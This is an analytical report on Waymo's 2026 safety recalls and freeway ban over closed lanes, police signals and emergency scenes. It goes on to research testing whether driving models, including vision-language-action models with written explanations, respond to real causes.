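Waymo filed a second recall, number 26E086, for the same kind of failure on 19 November. Its vehicles entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). As in the spring, there were no collisions or injuries.

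On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins quotes the filing. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had marked with cones. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the update kept cars away from closures but didn't improve their ability to recognise them, which would explain why it didn't help cars that encountered a closure anyway.

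California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways, effective 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones after the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. The DMV also cited a car that had apparently tried to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

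The DMV's main example was three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November. KQED reported on 17 November that it happened the previous week, which fits 9 November better, so these may be the same three cars as in the recall documents. If 5 November is right, the incident happened before the 6 November update and isn't evidence of whether the update worked. The 9 November entries are evidence of that in either case, because they came after it.

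Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere it had offered them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

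Press reports differ on the size of the November recall. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles, which is consistent with Wilkins's "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number from the June recall. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November one also covers the sixth.

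### A quiet summer

No Waymo car is known to have entered a closed freeway lane between 25 June, when the cars began returning to freeways, and 1 October. If the cars had entered closed lanes as often in those 98 days as they did in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, they would have done so about 27 times.

The June repair may have worked until something changed in the autumn. A software release could have undone part of the repair, as the August 2025 release had exposed an old fault around school buses, or the sixth-generation cars could have brought new problems. Or the cars may simply have driven fewer freeway miles in the summer, because Waymo only "began to resume" freeway service in June.

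It is also possible that cars entered closed lanes during the summer and that Waymo left those entries out by choosing 1 October as the start of its review. To tell whether the June repair failed from the start or stopped working later, investigators would need a count of entries for the whole period and the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

The number of correctly handled closures is also needed to work out how often the cars fail. If Waymo's cars came across 500 freeway closures a day, 11 entries in 40 days would be about one in 1,800, which would suggest that the system nearly always recognises a closure. If they came across 20 a day, it would be one in 73, which would suggest a serious gap in the system.

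### Whether roadworks count as rare

Waymo attributed the second recall to unusual circumstances, and a spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. But crews routinely close freeway lanes, often at night, when robotaxis are busy. Waymo's cars must also have encountered many closures before the company offered public rides on California freeways in November 2025, because, as a spokesperson told Paoletto, they had already been driving on those freeways for years.

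But individual closures differ. Suppose six features of a closure matter: which lane is closed, how the cones are spaced, which signs are up, how the site is lit, where the machinery stands and how the traffic is moving. If each feature can take four forms, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible layouts, so a fleet could drive past closures every night and still keep encountering new layouts.

This makes roadworks a good test of whether driving software learns the general rule that a line of cones means "keep out". "Unusual circumstances" is a reasonable excuse for a system that has to learn each layout separately, but it also implies that the system hasn't learned what the layouts have in common.

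A lane is also open most of the time, and software can learn that too well. Suppose a freeway lane is closed one time in 1,000, and a row of cones is 500 times as likely to appear beside a closed lane as beside an open one. The odds that a lane with cones is closed are then

(1 ÷ 999) × 500 ≈ 0.5

which is a probability of only about 33%. If the car also passes a closure sign that is just as informative, and the two clues are independent, the probability rises to 99.6%. Software that judges each clue separately could therefore remain unconvinced by evidence that is overwhelming when combined. This is one way in which a car could pass several warnings and still fail to recognise a closure, but Waymo hasn't disclosed whether its software works like this.

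Roadworks, then, are an edge case only by Koopman's broader definition.

### An incomplete patch or missing understanding

The repair was incomplete, since cars with the updated software still entered closed lanes. It is harder to tell whether missing understanding explains this. The best evidence that it does would be a repair that worked for familiar closures but failed for new ones. The entries on 9 November don't fit that pattern, because cones are the most common way to close a lane and the Bay Area cars had already driven between cones in May. Waymo's software seems to have failed again on a problem very close to the original one.

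One explanation is that the ranking was still wrong, so the cars recognised the cones but drove past them to avoid something else. The wording of the new recall gives a reason to doubt this. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he credits to the California DMV but links to the recall filing. The description doesn't mention other hazards, and if the words are Waymo's, the company now emphasises recognition.

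A wrong ranking can explain why a car swerves into a closed lane to avoid a merging truck, but not easily why it keeps going at speed once the truck is no longer a threat. Yet the June filing describes cars that "enter and drive at speed" in construction zones, and in November, according to Claims Journal, Waymo again described a vehicle that may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it.

Human drivers also stray into closed lanes, but they usually realise the mistake within seconds, because the other traffic is on the far side of the cones and there may be machinery ahead. They might have trouble getting out, since stopping on a freeway is dangerous and the cones are in the way, but they would at least slow down. If a self-driving car detected the same things and kept its speed, that would be a clear case of missing understanding.

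Waymo tried to deal with this in June by making its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. The published accounts don't give the cars' speeds after they entered closed lanes in the autumn, so it is unclear whether that part of the repair worked. If the cars slowed down soon after entering, the software had detected the construction zone too late. The case for missing understanding would be much stronger if they drove on at 65 mph past cones and machinery, because that would mean the software had not detected the zone.

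The best explanation for now is that the software has a persistent weakness in recognising closures, and a wrong ranking probably contributed in May. The weakness could come from missing understanding or from a narrower fault, such as giving the stored map too much weight. Engineers could correct the map's weight without giving the software any general idea of what a closed road is.

California's condition for lifting its order may produce better evidence. The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter. Road tests alone would provide that proof slowly. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, Waymo would have to get them past about 30,000 closures without entering any. Waymo can simulate that many, but replaying the 24 known entries would mostly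 show that the engineers had fixed those. Tests that close lanes in ways the engineers hadn't prepared for, such as with barrels, flares or a parked highway truck instead of cones, would be more informative.

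## Police directions, emergency scenes and dark traffic lights

Road crews close freeway lanes with cones and signs that follow published guidelines, so engineers can study them in advance. A police officer can close the same lane by parking across it, wave drivers through a red light, or stop them at a green one. When traffic lights fail, drivers take turns. Waymo's cars have had trouble in all these situations, where a person or a custom replaces the usual signs and signals.

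### An officer hidden from view

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. It filed its second recall over closed freeway lanes the same day, and both cover the same vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. According to Claims Journal, the intersection recall followed a collision in which a Waymo was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers writes that the cars "failed to stay stopped" for hand signals, so the car in the collision probably stopped for the officer, lost sight of them and drove on.

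A traffic light displays its instruction continuously, but an officer may raise a palm for only a second or two before turning to face the other street. Drivers who saw the palm wait until the officer waves them on. Software must store the last signal and follow it until the officer gives another or returns control to the traffic lights.

Software that used only the current camera image would obey the traffic light again as soon as a truck hid the officer. A 16-metre truck crossing at 5 metres per second would hide the officer for about three seconds. If the light was green and the car pulled away at 1.5 m/s², it would move nearly 7 metres in that time, which could put it in the path of cross traffic.

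If this is what happened, a sensing limit explains little, because the sensors had already detected the instruction. The failure resembles the way Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian, except that here the software had to keep track of an order. Engineers can easily add a rule to store the order, but deciding when it ends is harder, because the officer might have walked off to help someone or driven away. A car that waited forever would block the intersection, but one that waited only ten seconds might drive off while the officer was still holding traffic. Human drivers can usually tell whether the order still applies from what the other traffic is doing.

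Waymo finished installing a software update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. It had fixed earlier faults before filing recalls for them too. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asked why the company hadn't treated those fixes as recalls from the start. The cars have had the update for only about a month, too short a time to judge it.

### A moving roadblock

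Also on 6 November, a driverless Waymo tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, an incident that California's DMV later cited in its freeway ban. In a traffic break, highway patrol officers slow or stop all lanes behind their cars, often by weaving from side to side, so that crews can work on an empty road ahead. The crews on Interstate 280 were clearing debris.

Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, writes that the Waymo approached the line of stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. But Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, writes that the car "tried blasting past" two patrol cars and then tried to get round the one that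 swerved. Nobody was hurt.

The Waymo steered around the patrol cars, so its sensors had detected them. Traffic breaks are routine in California, so this is a poor example of a rare situation. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles with free space beside them. That would have been reasonable for two trucks, but the patrol cars were there to stop anyone from passing. Barmann wonders whether Waymo's software recognises police cars only when their lights are flashing. If so, it may not have recognised that the officers were holding back traffic, even though their driving made this obvious.

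In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls encountering a traffic break before he had ever heard of one. He slowed down and stayed behind the police because an officer swerving across the road "probably isn't looking for a race". This is only one driver's recollection, but it shows how a human driver can respond correctly without knowing the rule, by working out what the officer wants.

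Missing understanding is therefore a good explanation for the attempt to pass, although a rule against overtaking police who are holding back traffic would also have prevented it. The car's hesitation makes the case less clear, because the software may have given some weight to the police or may only have had low confidence that the gap was wide enough.

The incident is weak evidence about the update that Waymo finished installing that day, because the recall concerns intersections. But if the car already had the update, the software did not apply on the freeway whatever it had learned about obeying officers at intersections.

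### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes Waymos stopping at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

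Waymo explained the problem three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the blackout. But some cars sent requests for confirmation to remote assistance, and these came in a "concentrated spike" that staff couldn't keep up with. Cars waiting for answers then added to the congestion.

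A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally get five, so cars hardly ever wait. If the power cut raises the number to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to be answered. Even if requests then fall back to five a minute, clearing the backlog takes almost seven more minutes. Waiting cars may also block other robotaxis, which then send more requests.

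On an ordinary day, it makes sense for the car to ask for confirmation when a traffic light looks dark, because the light may be off or the software may have failed to detect that it is lit. Suppose one light in 100,000 is off at any time, and the software fails to detect one lit light in 10,000. Then only about 9% of the lights that look dark are really off. In a district where a power cut has turned off 90% of the lights, more than 99.99% of the lights that look dark are really off, so there is almost no need for confirmation.

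The cars therefore needed to take the power cut into account. A person would notice the dark shop windows, or remember that the last three traffic lights were out. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo decided to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross intersections more decisively. This should help in another large power cut, but it doesn't require the software to infer a power cut from what is visible on the street, and it may not help when a local fault turns off a few lights.

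The software had a suitable rule and applied it thousands of times. The main fault was that cars sometimes asked staff for confirmation instead of following the rule, even when staff couldn't keep up. Waymo admitted that the power cut exposed limits in procedures it had designed during its early deployment, IoT Insider reports. A check that causes little delay in a small fleet can stop traffic when hundreds of cars request it at once.

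Koopman's idea that a car can be safe if it asks for help also depends on the requests not all arriving at once. During the power cut, many cars were in effect requesting help with the same question, which staff could have answered once for the whole district.

Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections that evening. A car that treated one of those intersections as a four-way stop would have followed the wrong rule, because an officer's signals override the usual turn-taking.

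### The federal letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. According to NHTSA (2026), the agency had documented cars that:

- drove into active emergency scenes
- blocked ambulances and firefighters
- failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

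Morrison named no companies or incidents. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites Dallas media reports from May that a Waymo had partly blocked fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. Videos reportedly also show Waymos blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene. Waymo has the largest American fleet, so these examples don't show that its cars handle emergencies worse than competitors' cars.

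Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency", a term ISO also uses.

Emergency scenes can be rare for one driver but common for a fleet. If a car passes one every 10,000 miles on average, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year sees about one a year, while a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week sees almost 30 a day. A developer with a fleet that size can't reasonably say it had no chance to prepare for them.

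Morrison told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. He also warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers but specified no penalties (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Its November update on hand signals addresses part of the problem but wouldn't stop a car from blocking a fire truck. The company linked the update to a collision, not to Morrison's letter. In September, NACTO, an association of more than 100 North American cities and transit agencies, asked NHTSA in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) to update its guidance because first responders could not move driverless cars quickly from emergency scenes.

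### Laws written for a human driver

Some of these failures come from gaps in the software and others from gaps in the law.

| | The law is clear, but the software lacks or misranks the rule | The law assumes a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A car drives off while an officer is holding traffic | An officer wants to ticket an empty car or tell it to reverse |
| Who can fix it | The developer | Lawmakers and police, with the developer's help |
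| Typical fix | A software update | Notices to the company and a way to talk to its staff |

New traffic laws would do little about the failures in the middle column. Morrison notes that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews already face fines and even jail. Texas law also clearly required Waymo's cars to wait for school buses, but the software gave higher priority to getting out of the way.

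The right-hand column is different because even perfect software can't sign a ticket. Parking tickets cause less trouble than tickets for moving violations, such as illegal turns, because the vehicle's owner is responsible for a parking ticket. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo drove around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield, since nobody was in the car to remove it. The city could still hold Waymo responsible for the ticket.

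California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and it took effect in July 2026. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must report it to the DMV. The notice carries no fine, so its effect depends on how the DMV responds. The DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, which may matter more to Waymo than a fine of a few hundred dollars because it can take thousands of cars off the road.

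The same law requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link so that first responders at the scene can talk to a remote operator, and companies must keep a telephone line open for emergencies. Officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so.

Two minutes is fast enough if officials send the message early. A fire truck travelling at 30 mph covers a mile in that time, so a message sent as the truck left a station a mile away would reach the cars by the time the truck arrived. A message sent from the scene would be too late for the first truck. A car already stuck between other vehicles may be unable to leave.

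Atlanta's police have a similar procedure without a new traffic law. Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six Page Playbook for Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026) describes an order in force since May 2025. According to the order, Waymo's cars are designed to pull over for flashing emergency lights, unlock their doors and lower their windows so that a Waymo representative can talk to the officer. Officers can also call a 24-hour hotline. The order became widely known in February 2026, after a Waymo drove into an active police response. The order can help officers deal with a car that is already at a scene, but it doesn't prevent cars from driving into one.

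A phone call also takes time and attention that first responders may not have. "They're not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off," Morrison said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the traffic break on Interstate 280. Officers had to improvise, and blocking the car with their own vehicles was probably quicker than calling.

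### A federal driving test

In July 2026 Morrison also described plans for federal rules on how driverless cars must behave. NHTSA intends to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" the cars should have, then set tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has also begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

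NHTSA is also removing requirements that make sense only for human drivers. It has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, and plans to change others, such as those on mirrors. These changes would close a different legal gap, where the rules require equipment that a driverless car doesn't need. They won't help a car obey a police officer, but the behaviour tests might.

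By law, NHTSA's safety standards must be objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The easiest way to provide that certainty is for NHTSA to publish the exact tests in advance, but engineers could then prepare a car for those tests alone. For example, if the officer in a test always stood in the same place and made the same gesture, the result would show little about how the car responds to other officers.

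NHTSA could instead publish a range of possible scenes and draw some at random. Ten positions for the officer, 8 gestures, 5 kinds of clothing and 5 kinds of obstruction would give 2,000 scenes. A car that failed 5% of them would have about a 5% chance of passing all 60 scenes in a random draw. But manufacturers couldn't be certain of the result, since a slightly flawed car might pass one draw and fail the next. Random tests would be better evidence of understanding, but they might not meet Morrison's standard of certainty.

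### Whether more rules would be enough

The chipmaker Ambarella argues that no finite set of rules can cover emergency scenes. In its example, a fire truck stands at an angle across two lanes with its lights on and people moving around it. A human driver recognises an area to avoid, but perception software may only list a truck, a person, a cone and a light source. The company wants cars to run vision-language models that interpret such scenes. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells processors for these models.

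Ambarella goes too far when it says that the failures NHTSA describes are "almost never failures of perception". Morrison wrote about an inability to "detect and appropriately respond", which could include cars that didn't recognise a flare or a flashing light at all. Waymo already uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes, but its cars still make these mistakes, possibly because the model is too slow or has too little influence on the car's path. At 40 mph, a car travels about 36 metres while a model takes two seconds to interpret a scene.

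The case for rules is good because a short one would have prevented each Waymo failure whose sequence of events is known. The car at the intersection should have stayed stopped until the officer released it, the car on the freeway should not have passed police holding traffic, and the cars at dark lights should have crossed without requesting confirmation during a known power cut. Engineers can write and test such rules much faster than they can give a car general knowledge of what police do.

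But these rules depend on difficult judgements. To obey signals meant for the car, the software first has to work out which signals those are. Suppose an officer 20 metres away beckons to one of two cars in neighbouring lanes. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, the directions to the two cars differ by only about 10 degrees, so the software has to judge where the officer is pointing or looking to within about 5 degrees. Drivers also use context, such as which lane has been waiting longer.

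Signals can also conflict. Futurism describes a Waymo car that froze in front of a construction worker who was waving with one arm and pointing a stop sign at it. In 2019, Waymo first demonstrated that its cars could follow a police officer's signals. Shortly before the incident, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's program for first responders, including the cars' ability to respond to traffic officers' hand signals, met industry standards. Engineers could make the wave override the sign, but that would be dangerous if the worker was waving at someone else.

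Developers also can't simply program a car to stop whenever it is unsure. Staying still would have protected the pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi, and it protects children around a school bus. At an emergency scene, however, stopping may keep a car away from firefighters or put it in the way of their truck. NHTSA has complained both about cars getting too close to emergency crews and about cars blocking them. To decide whether and where to stop, the car has to estimate where the crews are trying to go.

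Hogan thinks developers will have to solve such problems one at a time, "just as you and I eventually figured these things out". But he responded correctly to the first traffic break he met, which suggests that people can handle some situations without having learned them first. If driving software can't do that, developers will need a new rule for each situation, and they will write some of those rules only after a failure.

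Developers could use two scenes that look alike to test whether a self-driving car responds to what a police officer is trying to do. In one, a patrol car with its lights off weaves across every lane to hold back traffic, a maneuver called a traffic break. In the other, it crosses the same lanes to reach an exit. A self-driving car that had not trained on traffic breaks would pass if it stayed behind the patrol car in the first scene and drove on normally in the second.

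## Experiments on whether driving models learn causes

Researchers can give a driving model the same scene twice with one thing changed and measure how far its planned path moves, which they can't do with a real crash. This can show whether the model responds to things that should affect its driving or to things that just tend to appear alongside them. Most of these experiments use research models, in simulators or on recorded drives.

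### The light on the dashboard

Many driving models learn by imitation: they are trained to copy what human drivers did in recorded situations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this can go wrong, using the example of two identical networks that learn from the same recordings. One receives only the view through the windscreen. The other also receives a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both match the human closely on the recordings, but the network with the dashboard view drives worse on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

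Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead. The brake light reacts one moment late, so it is still off when braking starts and still on just after braking ends.

| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Moments | Moments with braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On | 90 | 90 |
| Yes | Off | 10 | 10 |
| No | On | 10 | 0 |
| No | Off | 890 | 0 |

When the light is on, the driver is braking in 90 moments out of 100. Now suppose an engineer switches the light on at random. The driver ignores it and goes on braking for pedestrians, who are ahead in 10% of all moments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for this difference, in which "do" marks something that a person has set from outside:

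P(brake | light on) = 90%

P(brake | do(light on)) = 10%

The first probability comes from observation and the second from an intervention. Switching the light off at random would also give 10%, so the light does not affect the driver.

A network that braked only when the brake light was on would match the driver in 980 of the 1,000 moments. If it were driving the car, it would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

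Real driving data contains less obvious cues that can mislead a network in the same way as the dashboard light. One is the car's past positions, which show whether it was already slowing down. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared a network given these positions with one without them. The network with the history predicted the human's actions better on recordings it had not trained on, but when it drove, it collided about twice as often and covered about half the distance.

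To fix this, they trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they had demonstrated the method in simplified settings, where they had planted the misleading clue themselves. It instead studies a common problem that arises naturally, in which a network learns to repeat its own last action.

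The problem persists, and according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known form of it has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame the difference between the situations in the training recordings and those that a network's own driving leads to.

A good score on recorded driving can hide a serious fault, which supports critics who say that driving models pick up patterns without learning what causes them. But the fault comes from learning only by watching. A network that also drives in simulation, as Waymo's does before release, would soon hit something if it waited for the light before braking.

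### Deleting the cars that don't matter

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google Research and Waymo, used Waymo's recordings to test models that forecast where a car will go. Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that might have influenced the recording car's driver. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five marked it. On average, only 13% of road users counted as relevant, and the rest were mostly things like parked cars and distant traffic.

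The researchers then deleted road users from the data and ran the forecasts again. Each model proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. This is how much the error changed per scene, averaged over all the models:

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All the relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All the irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
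| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |

In the last two rows, a model that responded only to causes would not have changed its forecast. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 25–38%, depending on the model. In most scenes the change was small, but in a few it was over a metre, and occasionally as much as 8 metres.

Those percentages make the models look worse than they were, because they count both increases and decreases in error. One model, MultiPath++, had an average error of 0.376 metres before the deletions and 0.395 after, an increase of only 5%, and its forecast improved in 43% of scenes. In the last row of the table, where the researchers deleted equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant road users, deleting the relevant ones had almost three times the effect, so the models had learned something about which road users influence a driver.

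Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations for the remaining sensitivity. The models may have memorised accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. They may also have had little training on streets as empty as those left after most of the traffic was deleted. Some models seem to have used other cars to locate the road, although they also had a map. After the deletions, some of their forecasts no longer followed the road.

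More training data made the forecasts more accurate and less sensitive. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training also reduced one model's sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. These results modestly support the developers' view that ordinary engineering can make models rely less on accidental clues, though neither method removed the problem.

### Models that write down their reasons

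Some newer models write an explanation before they produce a path. The best known are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write a sentence for each scene that links a decision to its cause, such as nudging left because a stopped truck is blocking the right side of the lane. NVIDIA calls this a "chain of causation".

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how a driving model's one-sentence explanation and its path are connected. A vision-language model takes in camera images and the car's recent movement and writes the explanation. A second network then turns random noise into a path, using the first network's stored internal values for the images and the explanation. The path can therefore depend on the explanation, but it can also depend on the images alone. During training, the first network learns to reproduce reference explanations and the second learns to reproduce recorded paths.

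NVIDIA also tested the model's driving in simulation, because a model can match recorded paths well and still drive badly when small errors take it into situations that the recording doesn't contain. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses a simulator called AlpaSim, which rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and generates new camera views when the car leaves its recorded path. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the model generated a correct explanation at an all-way stop and yielded to the cars that had arrived first.

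A researcher has to replace the explanation to find out whether it affects the driving. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber AV Labs in *VLADriveBench*, using the driving simulator CARLA. They kept the images the same, swapped in different text, and measured the change in how far the model planned to drive. When they took out a model's own text and put it back unchanged, the planned path stayed exactly the same, so the swapping itself had no effect.

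| Model | Text inserted | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | An explanation it had written while braking | −0.44 m over 3 seconds |
| ORION | The same words in random order | −0.43 m over 3 seconds |
| ORION | The word "depicts" over and over | −0.85 m over 3 seconds |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A pedestrian is in the way | −0.35 m over 2 seconds |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | A car is in the way | −0.39 m over 2 seconds |
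| Alpamayo 1.5 | Accelerate | +0.08 m over 2 seconds |

ORION, a research model from another team, had seemed more trustworthy than Alpamayo because its path matched its stated intention more often. But observation alone was misleading, as with the dashboard light. Nonsense text slowed the car more than a real explanation did, so the meaning of the text did not control the car.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text, and the effect accumulated as it drove. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting text about a car in the way, the model drove 20 metres less than normal in six seconds. On an empty suburban road, it got stuck in all four attempts, and its explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished every time. CARLA's graphics look unlike the real streets on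 which NVIDIA trained the model, so it may have relied on text more than it would with real images. The researchers therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits.

Results with real camera images are less encouraging. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared the effect of changing a model's text with the effect of blacking out its cameras. Changing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's explanation moved its path 14–19% as far as the blackout did. For two other models, ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had more effect than changing its meaning.

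The researchers also checked whether the models' paths matched their written explanations. When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation called for a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes from one set of recordings.

This comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that explanations often describe movement relative to the scene, while paths are lists of coordinates. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, a car that drives 60 metres ends up about 6 metres to one side of where it was heading. If it also moved half a metre the other way within its lane, it would still end up on the same side. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests that its explanations were mostly about turns at junctions.

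In their other experiment, which is harder to explain away, Manalu and colleagues took the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, erased it from the camera images and ran the model again. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, so they depended on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed almost the same.

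### Knowing the answer and driving well

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked driving models about causes directly. In *CausalDriveBench*, they sorted the visible things in recorded scenes into three groups. At a junction, for example, a green light might be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb might become a reason to stop, and a parked car might be irrelevant. They then asked 13 models 7,285 questions, including what would happen if the light turned red and whether the car would have gone ahead if it had been red.

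The best model, NVIDIA's general model Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6% of the questions right, compared with about 46% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on a model of the same family, scored only 37%. Training it to drive seems to have made it worse at answering questions about driving. Scores below the guessing level probably reflect the format of the answers as well as knowledge, because Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it.

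They also found almost no relationship between a model's answers and the accuracy of its paths, with a correlation of −0.1. This is weak evidence because, with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. A more telling result is that most models, when asked to plan a path for the changed scene, either stayed close to the old path or overreacted.

In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with contradictory ones, and the model's path didn't change. This conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' results, but one scene is weaker evidence than many simulated runs. The explanation probably influences the path only in some scenes, depending on how clear the images are.

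Explanations can also improve driving without describing how the model made its decision. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had people assess a driving model's explanations and found that better explanations did not consistently go with better paths. Their training method scored 4% higher than the best existing method on a measure of how faithfully the text reflects the decision. Long written reasoning is also too slow for driving in real time, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), and faster versions may keep the performance gains but lose the faithfulness.

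A crash investigator therefore couldn't accept such a model's explanation as the reason for what the car did. If the text mentioned a pedestrian and the car hit one anyway, the network that produced the path might not have used the text. Conversely, a model that can't answer questions about red lights may still stop for them reliably. These experiments show that fluent explanations are poor evidence of causal knowledge, but not that driving models lack it.

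### Simulators that learned from safe drives

A driving model can also generate a video to predict what would follow an action. Waymo's simulator and GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve, both generate driving scenes in response to chosen actions. To be useful for safety, such a model has to predict the results of bad actions as well as good ones.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this on two research models, Vista and GEM, using 100 dashcam videos of real crashes. For each crash, the models received a single frame from half a second before impact and the path the car actually followed. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%.

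Instead of a crash, the videos often showed the simulated car leaving the path that the researchers had specified, for example by stopping. In others, the car in front kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a van in the way vanished. The researchers blame the training data, which consists almost entirely of drives that ended safely. In those drives, a driver who gets dangerously close to another car nearly always brakes or swerves in time. A model trained on them therefore shows the car stopping even when it is supposed to show what happens if the car keeps going. It predicts what drivers are usually observed to do, not the effect of an intervention that forces the car to continue.

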